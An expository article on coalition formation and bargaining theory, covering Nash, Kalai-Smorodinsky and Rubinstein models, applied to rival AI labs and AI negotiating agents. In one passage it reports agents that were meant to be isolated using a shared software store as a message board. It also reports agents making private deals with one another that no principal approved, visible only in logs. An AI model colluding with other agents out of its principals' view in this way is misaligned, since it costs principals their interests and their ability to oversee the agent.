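# Coalition Formation and Bargaining Among AI Developers and AI Agents

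## What a coalition and a bargain are

A coalition is a group of parties that agree to act together, and a bargain is the agreement that settles what each of them does and gets. Cooperative game theory and bargaining theory study which coalitions form and on what terms. Both developed in economics, largely after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944, and economists have applied them to cartels, customs unions, political parties and environmental treaties. The same problems now arise for frontier developers, or labs, which are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. They also arise for AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions towards a goal, when those agents negotiate for themselves or for a person or firm.

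### Two cases

Suppose several labs jointly paid for one safety-testing facility and sent their models to it. Each would save money and learn from the others' tests. Anthropic and OpenAI, two rival American labs, tried something like this on a small scale in June and early July 2025, when they ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) gives Anthropic's account. Both companies relaxed some of the safety filters around their models so that the tests could run, and they exchanged results before publishing. Anthropic's staff could not see the private reasoning text of OpenAI's models, so they had to leave out the tests that depend on it. They still learned about limitations in Anthropic's own models from OpenAI's results, and the work helped them improve their tools.

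In 2026 the two companies negotiated a legally binding version of their cross-testing arrangement. Each would reportedly get access to the other's commercial models through the ordinary programming interface, and neither would keep the data (Rai 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*). The talks reached the contract stage and then lapsed for unknown reasons, according to Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, a second-hand account on an investors' site. Ehsan's plausible guess is that a company that shows a rival where its model breaks suffers commercially at once, while it gets only a small share of the safety benefit. Labs can also have their models tested in other ways. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators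 and gave them deep access to its internal systems. A shared facility must offer labs more as such private arrangements improve.

The other case, from *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Albalak and colleagues, 2025), is a negotiation over computing power. Three research teams, each represented by an AI agent, must divide 200 GPUs, the chips that train AI models. The computer-vision team needs at least 60 and the language team at least 75, which leaves 65 for the data-science team and for anything the teams want beyond their minimums. The language team would like 100. Its agent should also keep some facts private, such as that with 85 GPUs the team could deliver its contract 15 days late for a penalty of only 10%.

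*SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) implemented the same problem with five coding agents sharing a machine that only one of them could use at a time. Each agent had its own program to reconstruct and its own deadline. The agents bid for turns with a budget of credits and could send each other private messages. Some agents formed a coalition by promising each other favourable turns for the rest of the task.

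### Players, worth and surplus

The players here are the labs or agents that can choose to join or stay out. A coalition is any group of players, including a single player, and the grand coalition contains all of them. Three players can form seven coalitions and ten can form 1,023, which is one reason bargaining gets harder as the number of players grows.

The worth of a coalition *S*, written *v(S)*, is the total value its members can secure by acting together. *The Core and the Equal Division Core* (Shinoda and Funaki, 2025) defines a cooperative game as a set of players *N* and a function *v* that assigns a number to each coalition.

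A single number per coalition is enough only if members can transfer value to one another one for one, as with money. Economists call this assumption transferable utility. Under it, a coalition worth 14 can divide the 14 among its members in any way. Chips fit the assumption less well. In the MAGPIE negotiation, the language team values chips in Europe more than chips in the eastern United States, so moving a chip from one team to another need not transfer an equal amount of value. The assumption becomes reasonable again if the teams can settle the difference with side payments, such as cash or budget credits.

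Two more terms describe what joining adds. A game is superadditive if merging two separate coalitions never lowers their total worth:

*v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T)*, for any coalitions *S* and *T* with no member in common.

The surplus is what an agreement adds to the sum of the parties' fallback payoffs, meaning the payoffs they would have without it.

Three hypothetical labs, A, B and C, are considering pooling their safety testing and some of their infrastructure. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

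| Coalition | Worth | Members' total if each works alone | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| A and C | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| B and C | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| A, B and C | 17 | 10 | 7 |

The game is superadditive. Any two labs earn more together than apart, and the third lab adds more to the pair than it earns alone. C earns 1 alone but adds 3 to the pair AB, B earns 3 alone but adds 7 to AC, and A earns 6 alone but adds 11 to BC. The labs therefore earn the most in total when all three join.

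The table makes one large simplification by fixing A's earnings alone at 6 whether or not B and C form a coalition. Ray (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Coalition Formation*, regards this as the main weakness of *v(S)*, because in many markets a firm's profit depends on how its competitors are grouped. He would reserve *v(S)* for cases where such effects are absent or small.

### Why A refuses an equal split

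If the three labs split the $17 billion a year equally, each would get about $5.67 billion. C would gain $4.67 billion over working alone and B would gain $2.67 billion, but A, which already earns $6 billion, would lose about $0.33 billion. A would therefore refuse, and unless somebody proposed other terms, the labs would forgo a surplus of $7 billion a year.

A can do this without being greedy or short-sighted, because a coalition can make its members richer in total and still make one of them poorer. That member will compare its share with its own fallback position, however large the total. In the example, there is plenty of room to fix the problem, since 6 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C take only 10 of the 17.

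Meeting each lab's individual minimum may still not be enough, because pairs can refuse too. Shinoda and Funaki give an example with three firms that earn nothing alone. Together they are worth 120, while AB is worth 100, AC 80 and BC 70. An equal split gives each firm 40, far above zero. But A and B can walk out and take 50 each, whereupon C can tempt A away with 60 and keep 20 for itself, and so on without end. (The core and the Shapley value are two of the theory's answers to the question of which division could settle such a quarrel.)

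Shinoda and Funaki also had Japanese students play games of this kind, bargaining freely in groups of three for real money. The grand coalition was always worth the most but formed in only 367 of 1,200 rounds, so superadditivity is a poor guide to who will join. Of those 367 agreements, 148 were equal three-way splits. The students earned nothing alone, so an equal split never left anyone worse off than staying out. Lab A can earn 6 alone, so the students' acceptance of equal splits isn't directly comparable to its case.

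### Who joins, who gets what, and what makes it hold

Bargaining over a coalition raises three questions that are easy to confuse: who joins, how the members divide the gain, and what makes them keep the agreement.

The labs already face questions about membership. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to launch a joint standards body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The organisers had not decided whether the body should run safety tests itself, and they expected to leave Meta and many developers of open models out of the first round of assessments, 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. In an arrangement like this, division usually means settling who pays for the tests, who sees the results and whose existing methods become the common standard, rather than splitting cash. Each of those choices favours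 some parties over others.

Parties can sign an agreement without settling what will make it hold. In November 2026, ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, joined six governments in a declaration that commits the companies to some independent testing and to shutting down systems that go wrong. Google and Meta had not signed, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that nobody has yet explained how the signatories will enforce it.

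Ray and Vohra (2013), in *Coalition Formation*, use a cartel to show why forming an agreement and enforcing it are different problems. During negotiations, a firm that is considering staying out has to predict what the others will do without it. They might form a smaller cartel, for example. Once the cartel has raised the price, each member is tempted to cheat, and the agreement survives only if the likely punishment outweighs the gain from cheating. A firm might refuse to join even if it would have kept to the agreement.

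### Cooperative and non-cooperative theory

Cooperative theory assumes that any agreement the parties reach can be made binding with few or no resources. For Ray, this assumption distinguishes it from noncooperative theory. The agreement might be enforced by a court, by social sanctions, or by the prospect of future dealings, and the players can be entirely selfish. The theory is used to work out, from the worths in the table, which coalitions and which divisions of 17 could withstand objections.

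Non-cooperative theory specifies what each player can do, in what order and with what knowledge. It then identifies equilibria, which are sets of strategies where no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Any agreement between the players must result from their individual moves.

The example of the three labs shows the difference. Suppose that A makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer for the grand coalition, that all three labs work alone if B or C refuses, and that a lab accepts when it is indifferent. B will accept 3 and C will accept 1, so A offers those amounts and keeps 13. If C makes the single offer instead, A gets 6, B gets 3, and C keeps 8. The seven worths are the same in both versions, but C's income rises from 1 to 8 because C makes the offer.

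A non-cooperative model can explain how procedure shapes a deal, but the analyst needs to know the procedure. Often there is no fixed procedure, and in ordinary negotiations anyone can propose anything at any time. Shinoda and Funaki argue that the cooperative model suits such bargaining better because it does not depend on an arbitrary order of moves.

Ray combines the two by modeling agreements that bind once signed but are reached through individual proposals and refusals. He uses these models to dispute the economist Ronald Coase's 1960 argument that parties with full information and enforceable contracts will always find an efficient bargain, one that leaves no joint gain unused. Ray argues that some players may do better by stopping at a smaller coalition, even when a coalition of everyone would produce more in total.

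The assumption that fits AI developers depends on the agreement. The contract that Anthropic and OpenAI discussed in 2026 would have been legally binding, so cooperative theory is a fair first approximation. If an agreement is only a public declaration with no enforcer, the analyst has to ask why each company would keep its word.

### Companies and AI agents as parties

The theory treats all players alike, but companies and AI agents bargain under quite different constraints.

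For companies, the law limits which coalitions are possible. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports lawyers' warnings that coordination among the large labs could count as restricting output and so breach American competition rules. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for a narrow antitrust waiver as part of his September 2026 call to slow frontier development. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, thinks the labs do not need one. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) quotes Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests. In the theory's terms, legal risk reduces the worth of a coalition of labs. If the risk is great enough, the labs are worth more apart than together, and superadditivity fails.

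Shareholders also complicate bargaining, because the owners of one lab may have money in another. Ehsan puts Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at roughly 27% and its gain on an investment in Anthropic at $3.2 billion in one quarter. An investor in both might welcome a deal that an investor in only one would oppose. Secrecy is another complication, because a company that can query a rival's model at will can train a cheaper imitation on the answers (distillation). This risk probably explains why the draft cross-testing deal barred each side from keeping data.

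AI agents are faster and far cheaper to deploy than human negotiators. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports on about 120,000 negotiations between agents. It also cites Walmart, which in 2022 used an automated negotiator to renegotiate supplier contracts that human staff could not feasibly have handled one by one. An operator can also copy an agent, so the number of players is partly the operator's choice. Kumar and colleagues cite an incident at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another turned a shared store of software into a message board. The agents invented conventions such as HOLD and VETO and pressed each other to keep earlier commitments.

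Agents are also software, which other parties can in principle inspect, unlike a board's intentions. How much this helps is uncertain, since a readable program may call on a model whose behaviour is hard to predict. A contract in code is a more modest use of the same advantage, because the parties can run it and see what it prescribes. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) describes experiments in which agents negotiate their own contracts, some of them in code. Across a range of models, the agents performed poorly in asymmetric settings, and lab A and lab C are in such a setting.

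Most agents bargain on behalf of a human principal, the person or firm whose interests they are supposed to serve. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) therefore recommends judging an agent by how well its strategy matches the principal's intent and tolerance for risk, as well as by how many deals it closes and how much surplus it captures. An agent can depart from its principal's intent without any ill will. Kumar and colleagues saw agents give up a better turn on the shared machine to honour deals with other agents that no principal had approved. The agents made these deals largely in private messages, so a principal would learn of them only by reading the logs.

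## Dividing a gain between two parties

A deal between labs A and B in the earlier example creates a surplus of 5. The obvious division gives each lab half of the surplus on top of what it earns alone, which leaves A with 8.5 and B with 5.5. The three best-known rules for two-party bargains all give this division when utility is transferable, but they can give different divisions when value can't be transferred as freely.

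### Nash's problem and his four axioms

John Nash gave the subject its modern form in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), which reduced a negotiation to a feasible set and a disagreement point. The feasible set contains every pair of payoffs the parties could reach by agreement, and the disagreement point is the pair they receive if they do not agree. The payoffs are utilities, numbers that represent how strongly a party prefers one outcome to another, including outcomes that depend on chance. Utility has no natural zero or unit, so Nash set each party's zero at its disagreement payoff. He also let the parties agree to choose between two deals by tossing a coin. This makes the feasible set convex, meaning that it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points.

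Nash's example has two people, Bill and Jack, who can swap goods but have no money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and Jack gives Bill a pen, a toy and a knife. By Nash's figures, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, and no other swap gives a higher product of their gains than 12 × 5 = 60. If they could also use money, and valued it equally, Bill would keep the ball and pay Jack, and each would gain 9.

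A second example shows how the rules differ. Two hypothetical labs, P and Q, plan to share a computing cluster and cannot pay each other. Setting it up entirely for P gives P a gain of 10 and Q nothing. A mixed set-up gives P 5 and Q 8, and one that excludes P gives P 0 and Q 8. The labs can divide the year between set-ups, and without a deal both get 0. With P's gain listed first, the feasible set has corners (0,0), (10,0), (5,8) and (0,8). The dispute is over which point to choose on the edge from (10,0) to (5,8), where each extra unit for P reduces Q's gain by 1.6 units.

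The Nash bargaining solution is the division that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point:

*(x − a)(y − b)*, where *x* and *y* are the payoffs from the deal and *(a, b)* is the disagreement point.

For P and Q the disagreement point is (0,0), so the product is *xy*. On the disputed edge, *y = 16 − 1.6x*, so the product is *x(16 − 1.6x)*, which is largest at *x* = 5. The Nash solution is therefore (5, 8), with a product of 40.

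Multiplying gains may look arbitrary. Nash's achievement was to show that it is the only rule that meets four conditions, or axioms, which Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, sets out as follows:

1. Efficiency (or Pareto optimality): no other feasible agreement would make one party better off without hurting the other.
2. Symmetry: if the two parties' positions are interchangeable, they get equal payoffs. Nash read this as equal bargaining skill.
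3. Scale invariance: changing the zero or the unit of one party's utility does not change the actual agreement.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the parties would choose some agreement from a large set, and the set then shrinks but still contains that agreement, they choose it again.

The cluster example shows how the axioms determine the answer. The argument starts with a larger feasible set, a triangle with corners (0,0), (10,0) and (0,16). If Q's utility is measured in units 1.6 times as large, the triangle becomes symmetric, with corners at (10,0) and (0,10). Symmetry and efficiency then require (5,5), which scale invariance turns back into (5,8) in the old units. Removing every agreement that gives Q more than 8 leaves exactly the feasible set of P and Q. This set still contains (5,8), so independence requires the parties to choose it. Nash's general proof works the same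 way. He rescales the utilities, encloses the feasible set in a larger symmetric one that touches it at the point with the highest product, and then cuts the larger set back down.

### The objection to independence

The last step is the controversial one. In the triangle, Q could get at most 16 and settled for 8, half of its best case. After the cut, Q's best case is 8 and Q gets all of it, while P still gets half of its best case of 10. P could reasonably complain that the halving of Q's best case should affect the division.

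Nash answered that if two rational people would agree on (5,8) with all the options open, they should be just as willing to agree beforehand not to consider options they would reject anyway. This argument is good if the rejected options played no part in reaching the agreement, but weaker if Q used its hope of 16 to justify asking for 8.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four axioms also leads to a unique solution. They kept efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance but replaced independence with individual monotonicity, which requires that a party not end up worse off when the feasible set grows and the other party's best case stays the same.

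Nash's rule breaks this condition. Suppose the cluster's mixed set-up was at first less productive, so that the corners were (0,0), (10,0), (7.5,4) and (0,8). The Nash solution is then (7.5,4). Engineers later improve the mixed set-up, which makes (5,8) possible. Every old option is still available, and the parties' highest possible payoffs are still 10 and 8, but P's payoff falls from 7.5 to 5. If P expected this, it would have a reason to block the improvement or conceal it.

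The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of its best possible gain and makes that fraction as large as possible. The best possible gains are 10 for P and 8 for Q, so the solution lies where the line *y = 0.8x* meets the edge *y = 16 − 1.6x*, at (6.67, 5.33), which gives each lab two-thirds of its best possible gain. Before the engineers' improvement, the same rule would have given (6, 4.8), so both labs benefit from the improvement.

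### Equal gains and the comparison of utilities

Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, one party can still lose when the other's prospects improve. If the feasible set of P and Q grew back into the triangle, Q's best case would rise from 8 to 16 and the solution would move from (6.67, 5.33) to (5, 8). P would lose 1.67 because Q had gained options that they don't use.

In 1977 Ehud Kalai characterised a rule that prevents this. As Kıbrıs presents it, the rule satisfies strong monotonicity, which means that no party loses when the feasible set grows. The rule gives both parties the same gain over the disagreement point and makes that gain as large as possible. For P and Q this means *x = 16 − 1.6x*, which gives (6.15, 6.15). The answer is the same in the triangle.

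The equal-gains rule gives up scale invariance, because it requires comparing a unit of P's utility with a unit of Q's. If the numbers used for Q's benefits were doubled and nothing else changed, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules would still select the same division of the cluster. The equal-gains rule would instead select a division that gives P 7.62 and Q only 3.81 in the original units, because Q's 3.81 would be recorded as 7.62.

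Two parties' gains are easy to compare when both are in money, although this treats a dollar as equally valuable to a rich party and a poor one. The comparison is much harder when one lab gains revenue and the other gains, say, a lower chance of a serious accident. The labs would first have to agree on how much revenue a given reduction in risk is worth, and that could be as contentious as the original bargain.

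### Why P and Q want different rules

| Rule | P's gain | Q's gain | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 5 | 8 | 13 | 40 |
| Equal gains | 6.15 | 6.15 | 12.31 | 37.9 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 6.67 | 5.33 | 12 | 35.6 |

P does best under Kalai-Smorodinsky and Q does best under Nash. Both rank equal gains in the middle.

Q benefits from Nash's rule because that rule compares percentage changes. At (5,8), giving P another 0.05 would raise P's gain by 1% and reduce Q's by 0.08, which is also 1%. Beyond that point, any further move towards P reduces Q's gain by a larger percentage than it raises P's. P benefits from the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule because P has the higher best case, and it can point out that (5,8) gives it only half of its maximum of 10 while Q gets its full 8. Under equal gains neither argument matters, so P gets less than it would under Kalai-Smorodinsky and Q gets less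 than it would under Nash.

All three rules produce efficient divisions and treat the parties symmetrically, so neither lab can dismiss the other's preferred rule as a mistake. Two agents that insist on different reasonable rules may therefore fail to agree.

### Bargaining by alternating offers

The axioms don't describe how the parties negotiate. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950) reaches a solution another way, by modeling the negotiation itself as a non-cooperative game. In the version published in 1953, both parties state their demands simultaneously and get them only if the demands are compatible. Almost any division can be an equilibrium of this game, since a party that expects its opponent to demand 70% can do no better than ask for 30%. To narrow the possibilities, Nash assumed that the parties are slightly unsure which demands are feasible. As that uncertainty shrinks,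 the equilibrium approaches the division with the largest product of the two parties' utility gains.

Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model is closer to ordinary haggling. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) explains it and gives a short proof. Suppose P and Q have one unit of money to divide. P proposes a split, and Q accepts or refuses. If Q refuses, Q makes a proposal one round later, and they keep taking turns until one accepts, with no limit on the number of rounds. P values a unit received one round later at only *d₁* units today, and Q values it at *d₂*. Both numbers are between 0 and 1, and a more patient party has a higher one.

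The model admits only credible threats. Each party's plan must be its best course at every point in the talks, so Q can't gain by vowing to refuse an offer that it would in fact prefer to take. (Game theorists call this subgame-perfect equilibrium.)

Let *x* be the share that P keeps when P proposes, and *y* the share that Q keeps when Q proposes. P should offer Q just as much as Q would get by refusing and waiting a round, and Q should do the same for P:

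*1 − x = d₂y* and *1 − y = d₁x*.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives *x = 1 − d₂(1 − d₁x)*, and therefore

*x = (1 − d₂) / (1 − d₁d₂)*.

With *d₁* = 0.9 and *d₂* = 0.8, P keeps 0.2/0.28 = 0.714 and Q gets 0.286. Q accepts at once because refusing would gain it nothing. If it refused, it would propose next and keep 0.357, but after a round's delay that is worth only 0.8 × 0.357 = 0.286 to it.

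Avner Shaked and John Sutton gave a short proof that there is no other equilibrium. Let *m* be the least P could get as proposer in any equilibrium, and *M* the most Q could get as proposer. Q will accept anything better than *d₂M*, so *m* is at least *1 − d₂M*. P can always refuse Q's offer and get at least *d₁m*, so *M* is at most *1 − d₁m*. Together these imply that *m* is at least *(1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂)*. The same argument with least and most exchanged shows that P cannot get more than this.

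Patience increases a party's share because that share depends on how much the party would lose by refusing an offer. Q loses a fifth of the value of any later deal each time it refuses, while P loses only a tenth, so P can offer Q less and Q will still accept. If Q became as patient as P, with both discount factors at 0.9, P's share as first proposer would fall from 0.714 to 0.526. A company that needs a deal before its money runs out is impatient in this sense and should expect worse terms than a rival that can wait.

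The division also depends on the form of the cost of delay. If each party loses a fixed sum per round and P loses less than Q, P gets everything when it proposes first, however small the difference. If the sums are equal and small, there are many equilibria, and in some of them the parties agree only after a delay.

### From frequent offers to the Nash solution

Part of P's 0.714 comes from speaking first. If Q had opened, P would have received 0.643. This advantage fades as the rounds get shorter. If the parties can exchange ten offers in the time that one took before, with the same loss of value over that time, P gets 0.683 when it opens and 0.676 when Q does. In the limit P's share is

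*r₂ / (r₁ + r₂)*,

where *r₁* and *r₂* are the rates at which delay erodes the value of a deal to P and to Q. Here they are about 0.105 and 0.223, so P's share approaches 0.679 whoever starts. Two equally patient parties split the money in half, as Nash's rule would have them do. When their patience differs, the limit is a weighted Nash solution, which raises each gain to a power before multiplying, and the more patient party has the larger power.

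Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, analysed a second reason to settle, the risk that talks break down. Suppose that delay itself does not reduce either party's gain, but that after every refusal there is a probability *p* that the talks end for good and both parties get 0. A party will then accept any offer worth at least *1 − p* times what it would get by proposing next. P's gain under Q's proposal is therefore *1 − p* times its gain under its own proposal, and the same holds for Q, so the two proposals have the same product of gains. As *p* falls towards 0, the proposals converge along the edge of the feasible set to the point where that product is highest.

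For the shared cluster, if the risk of breakdown is 10%, P opens by asking for 5.5 and offering Q 7.2. If the risk is 1%, P asks for 5.05 and offers 7.92. As the risk falls, the division approaches (5, 8), which is the one Q wanted.

An argument that the economist Frederik Zeuthen made in 1930 helps explain Q's strength. Suppose P holds out for the Kalai-Smorodinsky division and Q for the Nash one. P can accept 5 now or try for 6.67, which is worthwhile only if the risk of collapse is below 25%. Q can accept 5.33 or try for 8, and it can tolerate a risk of up to 33%. P can tolerate less risk, so it should give way. The game theorist John Harsanyi later built this idea into a model whose outcome is again the Nash solution, according to the 1989 survey by Binmore and colleagues.

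These results are much better grounds than the axioms alone for thinking that the Nash solution describes real bargaining. But they depend on details such as how finely the parties can divide the money. If they can divide a dollar only into whole cents and both have a *d* above 0.99, any division can be an equilibrium. Binmore and colleagues don't regard this as a serious problem because they doubt that people measure delay more finely than money. It could be more serious for AI agents, which can exchange offers in seconds and lose almost nothing by waiting another round.

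### Prediction or prescription

Nash wanted to find how much satisfaction each party should expect from the bargain, which suggests a prediction, but he also called the solution a "fair bargain", which suggests a recommendation. Kıbrıs separates the two readings. A rule that describes what bargainers will do should be judged against real negotiations, while one that advises them, as an arbitrator would, should be judged by whether its results are desirable.

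Nash's rule has a poor record of describing how people divide money. In *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, Navarro and Veszteg (2020) had 210 volunteers in Paris and Tokyo, nearly all students, bargain in pairs over 150 virtual hens whose eggs earned them real cash. Each pair had five minutes and could send any messages and offers. The volunteers faced up to twelve situations, which differed in how many eggs the hens laid, in taxes and in what each person would get without a deal.

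In one situation, each person would keep 30 hens if they failed to agree, but one person's hens laid twice as many eggs. Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule are scale invariant, so the difference in eggs doesn't change the division they predict, which is 75 hens each. Kalai's rule, which equalises what the two people gain from the deal, predicts 90 hens for the person with the less productive ones and 60 for the other. The most common deal was 100 and 50, which gave both people the same total earnings.

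Across all the situations, 45.5% of agreements split earnings exactly equally. The Nash solution matched 27.7% of agreements, equal gains 24.4% and Kalai-Smorodinsky 12.7%, with some overlap because the rules often give the same split. The best predictor on average was the deal-me-out rule, which splits earnings equally unless that would leave one party below its fallback position. In that case, that party gets its fallback and the other takes the rest.

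The prediction of efficiency held up well, as about 86% of pairs reached a deal and 99% of those deals distributed all the hens. But 15% of the agreements gave someone less than they would have had by walking away, which Nash and his successors had thought too irrational to consider. Equal splits made up 32% of agreements when they left the stronger party 17% below its fallback, and none when they left it 62% below. The three-way equal split that Lab A refuses would leave it less than 6% below its fallback, so many of these volunteers might have accepted in its place, though a company that answers to shareholders has less freedom to be generous.

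The evidence on independence is mixed. Navarro and Veszteg found that taxes had little effect when they ruled out only agreements people weren't choosing, as the axiom requires. But *The Attraction and Compromise Effects in Bargaining* (Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen, 2021) found that bargainers were drawn to an option when it lay between two others or was plainly better than another option. An option that nobody takes can therefore influence the outcome. These effects were weaker when an equal split was available.

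None of this refutes Nash's theorem, which concerns utilities, not cash. Someone who dislikes unequal outcomes gets less utility from a lopsided deal than the money suggests, and a Nash solution calculated from that person's true utilities might be close to an equal split. But an analyst who may adjust the utilities after seeing the result can make the rule fit almost any outcome. People tend to equalise payoffs they can see, and rival labs usually can't see how much a deal is worth to each other, so they may be less inclined to split gains equally than the laboratory subjects were.

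The Nash solution has a different weakness as advice to an arbitrator. In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union and a country that wants to join negotiate over the tariff the country may keep on European goods. When both sides are indifferent to risk, Nash's rule sets the tariff halfway between the extremes. If the country becomes more afraid of the talks failing, the tariff falls to a third of the maximum. That is a believable forecast, since nervous negotiators do tend to settle for less, but fear is a strange reason for an arbitrator to award someone a smaller share. The rule also gives each side a reason to misstate its preferences, because a party does best by claiming to be as indifferent to risk as it plausibly can.

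## Fallback positions, outside offers and threats

Every rule for dividing the gain from a deal starts from what the parties get without one. For a lab negotiating with a rival, this could include the income it earns while the talks continue, a contract it could sign with another firm, or the harm it could do to the rival if the talks fail. These are all fallback positions, but they affect the terms of a deal in different ways.

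The disagreement point is the pair of payoffs the parties receive until they agree, or if they never do. An outside option is what a party gets by leaving the talks for good and dealing elsewhere. A threat is an action a party says it will take if talks fail, chosen to improve its terms. Suppose two equally patient parties have 10 to divide and can exchange offers quickly. The second party has nothing to fall back on, so the division depends on the first party's fallback.

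| The first party's fallback | First party gets | Second party gets |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 5 |
| A disagreement payoff of 3 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| An outside option of 3 | 5 | 5 |
| An outside option of 7 | 7 | 3 |
| A believed threat that would leave the parties with −1 and −5 | 7 | 3 |

### Why an outside option of 3 changes nothing

The first party receives a disagreement payoff of 3 while the two sides argue, so a deal adds only 7. The parties split the 7 equally, which gives the first party 6.5 in total and the second 3.5.

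A party gets its outside option only if it leaves the negotiation. If the option is worth 3 and the party expects 5 from a deal, it has no reason to leave, and the other side can ignore a threat to do so. If the option is worth 7, leaving is better than accepting 5, so the other side has to offer 7. It needn't offer more, because 7 is enough to keep the party from leaving.

Rubinstein's model of alternating offers illustrates this. If two parties are dividing a deal worth 10 and each round of delay reduces its value by a tenth, the proposer keeps 5.26 and the responder accepts 4.74. If the responder could also leave and get 3 elsewhere, the offer would stay the same, because the responder would rather wait for its turn to propose than take the 3. If it could get 7 elsewhere, it would leave unless offered at least that much, so the proposer would offer exactly 7. If both parties could get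 6 elsewhere, they would make no deal, since 10 is not enough to give each 6.

In their 1986 article, Binmore and colleagues argued that the choice of disagreement point should depend on why the parties settle. If they settle to avoid delay, the disagreement point should be their payoffs during a deadlock, such as each side's income during a strike over wages. If they settle because some outside event might end the talks, it should be the payoffs they would have after the breakdown.

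A negotiator can also have both motives at once. Suppose the first party would have 3 after a breakdown and nothing during a deadlock. The 1989 survey by Binmore and colleagues gives a formula for such cases. If the chance that talks collapse in a given month equals the fraction of the deal's value lost to a month's delay, half of the 3 counts as the first party's fallback, and it gets 5.75. The same contract with another firm can therefore add 1.5, 0.75 or nothing to a negotiator's share, depending on whether the negotiator might be forced to fall back on it or could only choose to.

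These results depend on small procedural details. In the model above, a party can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer, so its opponent always has a last chance to persuade it to stay. Avner Shaked studied markets in which a trader can make an offer by telephone and hang up if the other side refuses. His model has several equilibria, and in some of them the other side believes a trader who says an offer is final. AI agents that bargain through software can probably break off talks as easily as a trader on the telephone, so the result for outside options may hold less reliably for them.

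### How people treat fallbacks

Economists had often put outside options into Nash's formula as if they were disagreement payoffs. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, tested that convention against the strategic prediction that an option matters only if a bargainer would otherwise leave. In the example, a bargainer with an outside option of 3 would get 6.5 under the convention and 5 under the strategic prediction. With an option of 7, the bargainer would get 8.5 and 7, respectively. The strategic prediction did well by comparison when people bargained in the experiment.

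A later experiment largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions. Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, varied outside options, the cost of delay, the chance of termination and who moved first. Bargainers often wasted part of the gain. Players without an outside option asked for more than the theory predicted, and players with one seemed to expect this. Behaviour still tended to shift in the predicted direction.

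People also make too little use of their disagreement payoffs. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) had subjects earn these payoffs instead of assigning them, which might have made the subjects feel more entitled to use them. About a quarter of the time, one person's disagreement payoff was more than half of the total, so an equal split would have left that person worse off. Subjects still responded to their bargaining position less than theory predicts. Like the success of the deal-me-out rule in the experiment with virtual hens, this suggests that many people treat any fallback as a minimum and don't subtract it from the total before dividing the rest.

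A fallback may also have little effect because the other side can't check it. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) examines parties who each know only their own fallback. If value passes between them at a constant rate, as money does, or if their fallbacks are unrelated, no procedure can both guarantee an efficient deal and give a party with a better fallback a higher expected payoff. A lab that wants better terms because of a strong fallback therefore has to prove it has one, or accept that some worthwhile deals will fail.

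### Nash's theory of threats

So far the fallbacks have been facts about the parties' circumstances. Nash let the parties choose them in the 1953 version of *Two-Person Cooperative Games*. In his model, each party first commits itself to something it will do if they fail to agree. The two commitments would give the parties payoffs of *t₁* and *t₂*, which become the disagreement point, and the parties then bargain as before. With 10 to divide and transferable utility, the first party gets *t₁* plus half of the surplus:

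*t₁ + (10 − t₁ − t₂)/2 = (10 + t₁ − t₂)/2*.

Suppose the first party can start a price war that would cost it 1 and its rival 5. The threat moves the disagreement point to (−1, −5), and the first party gets (10 − 1 + 5)/2 = 7. It gains 2 from a threat it never has to carry out. Its payoff depends on the difference between *t₁* and *t₂*, so a threat helps whenever it would hurt the other party more than the party making it.

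The second party can threaten too. Suppose it can bring a lawsuit that would cost the second party 2 and the first party 4, on top of any damage from a price war.

| Payoffs if talks fail | No lawsuit | Lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| No price war | 0, 0 | −4, −2 |
| Price war | −1, −5 | −5, −7 |

The first party wants the difference in its favour as large as possible, and the second wants it as small as possible. The price war raises the difference by 4 whatever the second party does, and the lawsuit lowers it by 2 whatever the first party does, so both parties make their threats. The difference is then 2, so the deal gives the first party 6 and the second party 4. Nash proved that his threat game always has an equilibrium and that every equilibrium leads to the same agreement.

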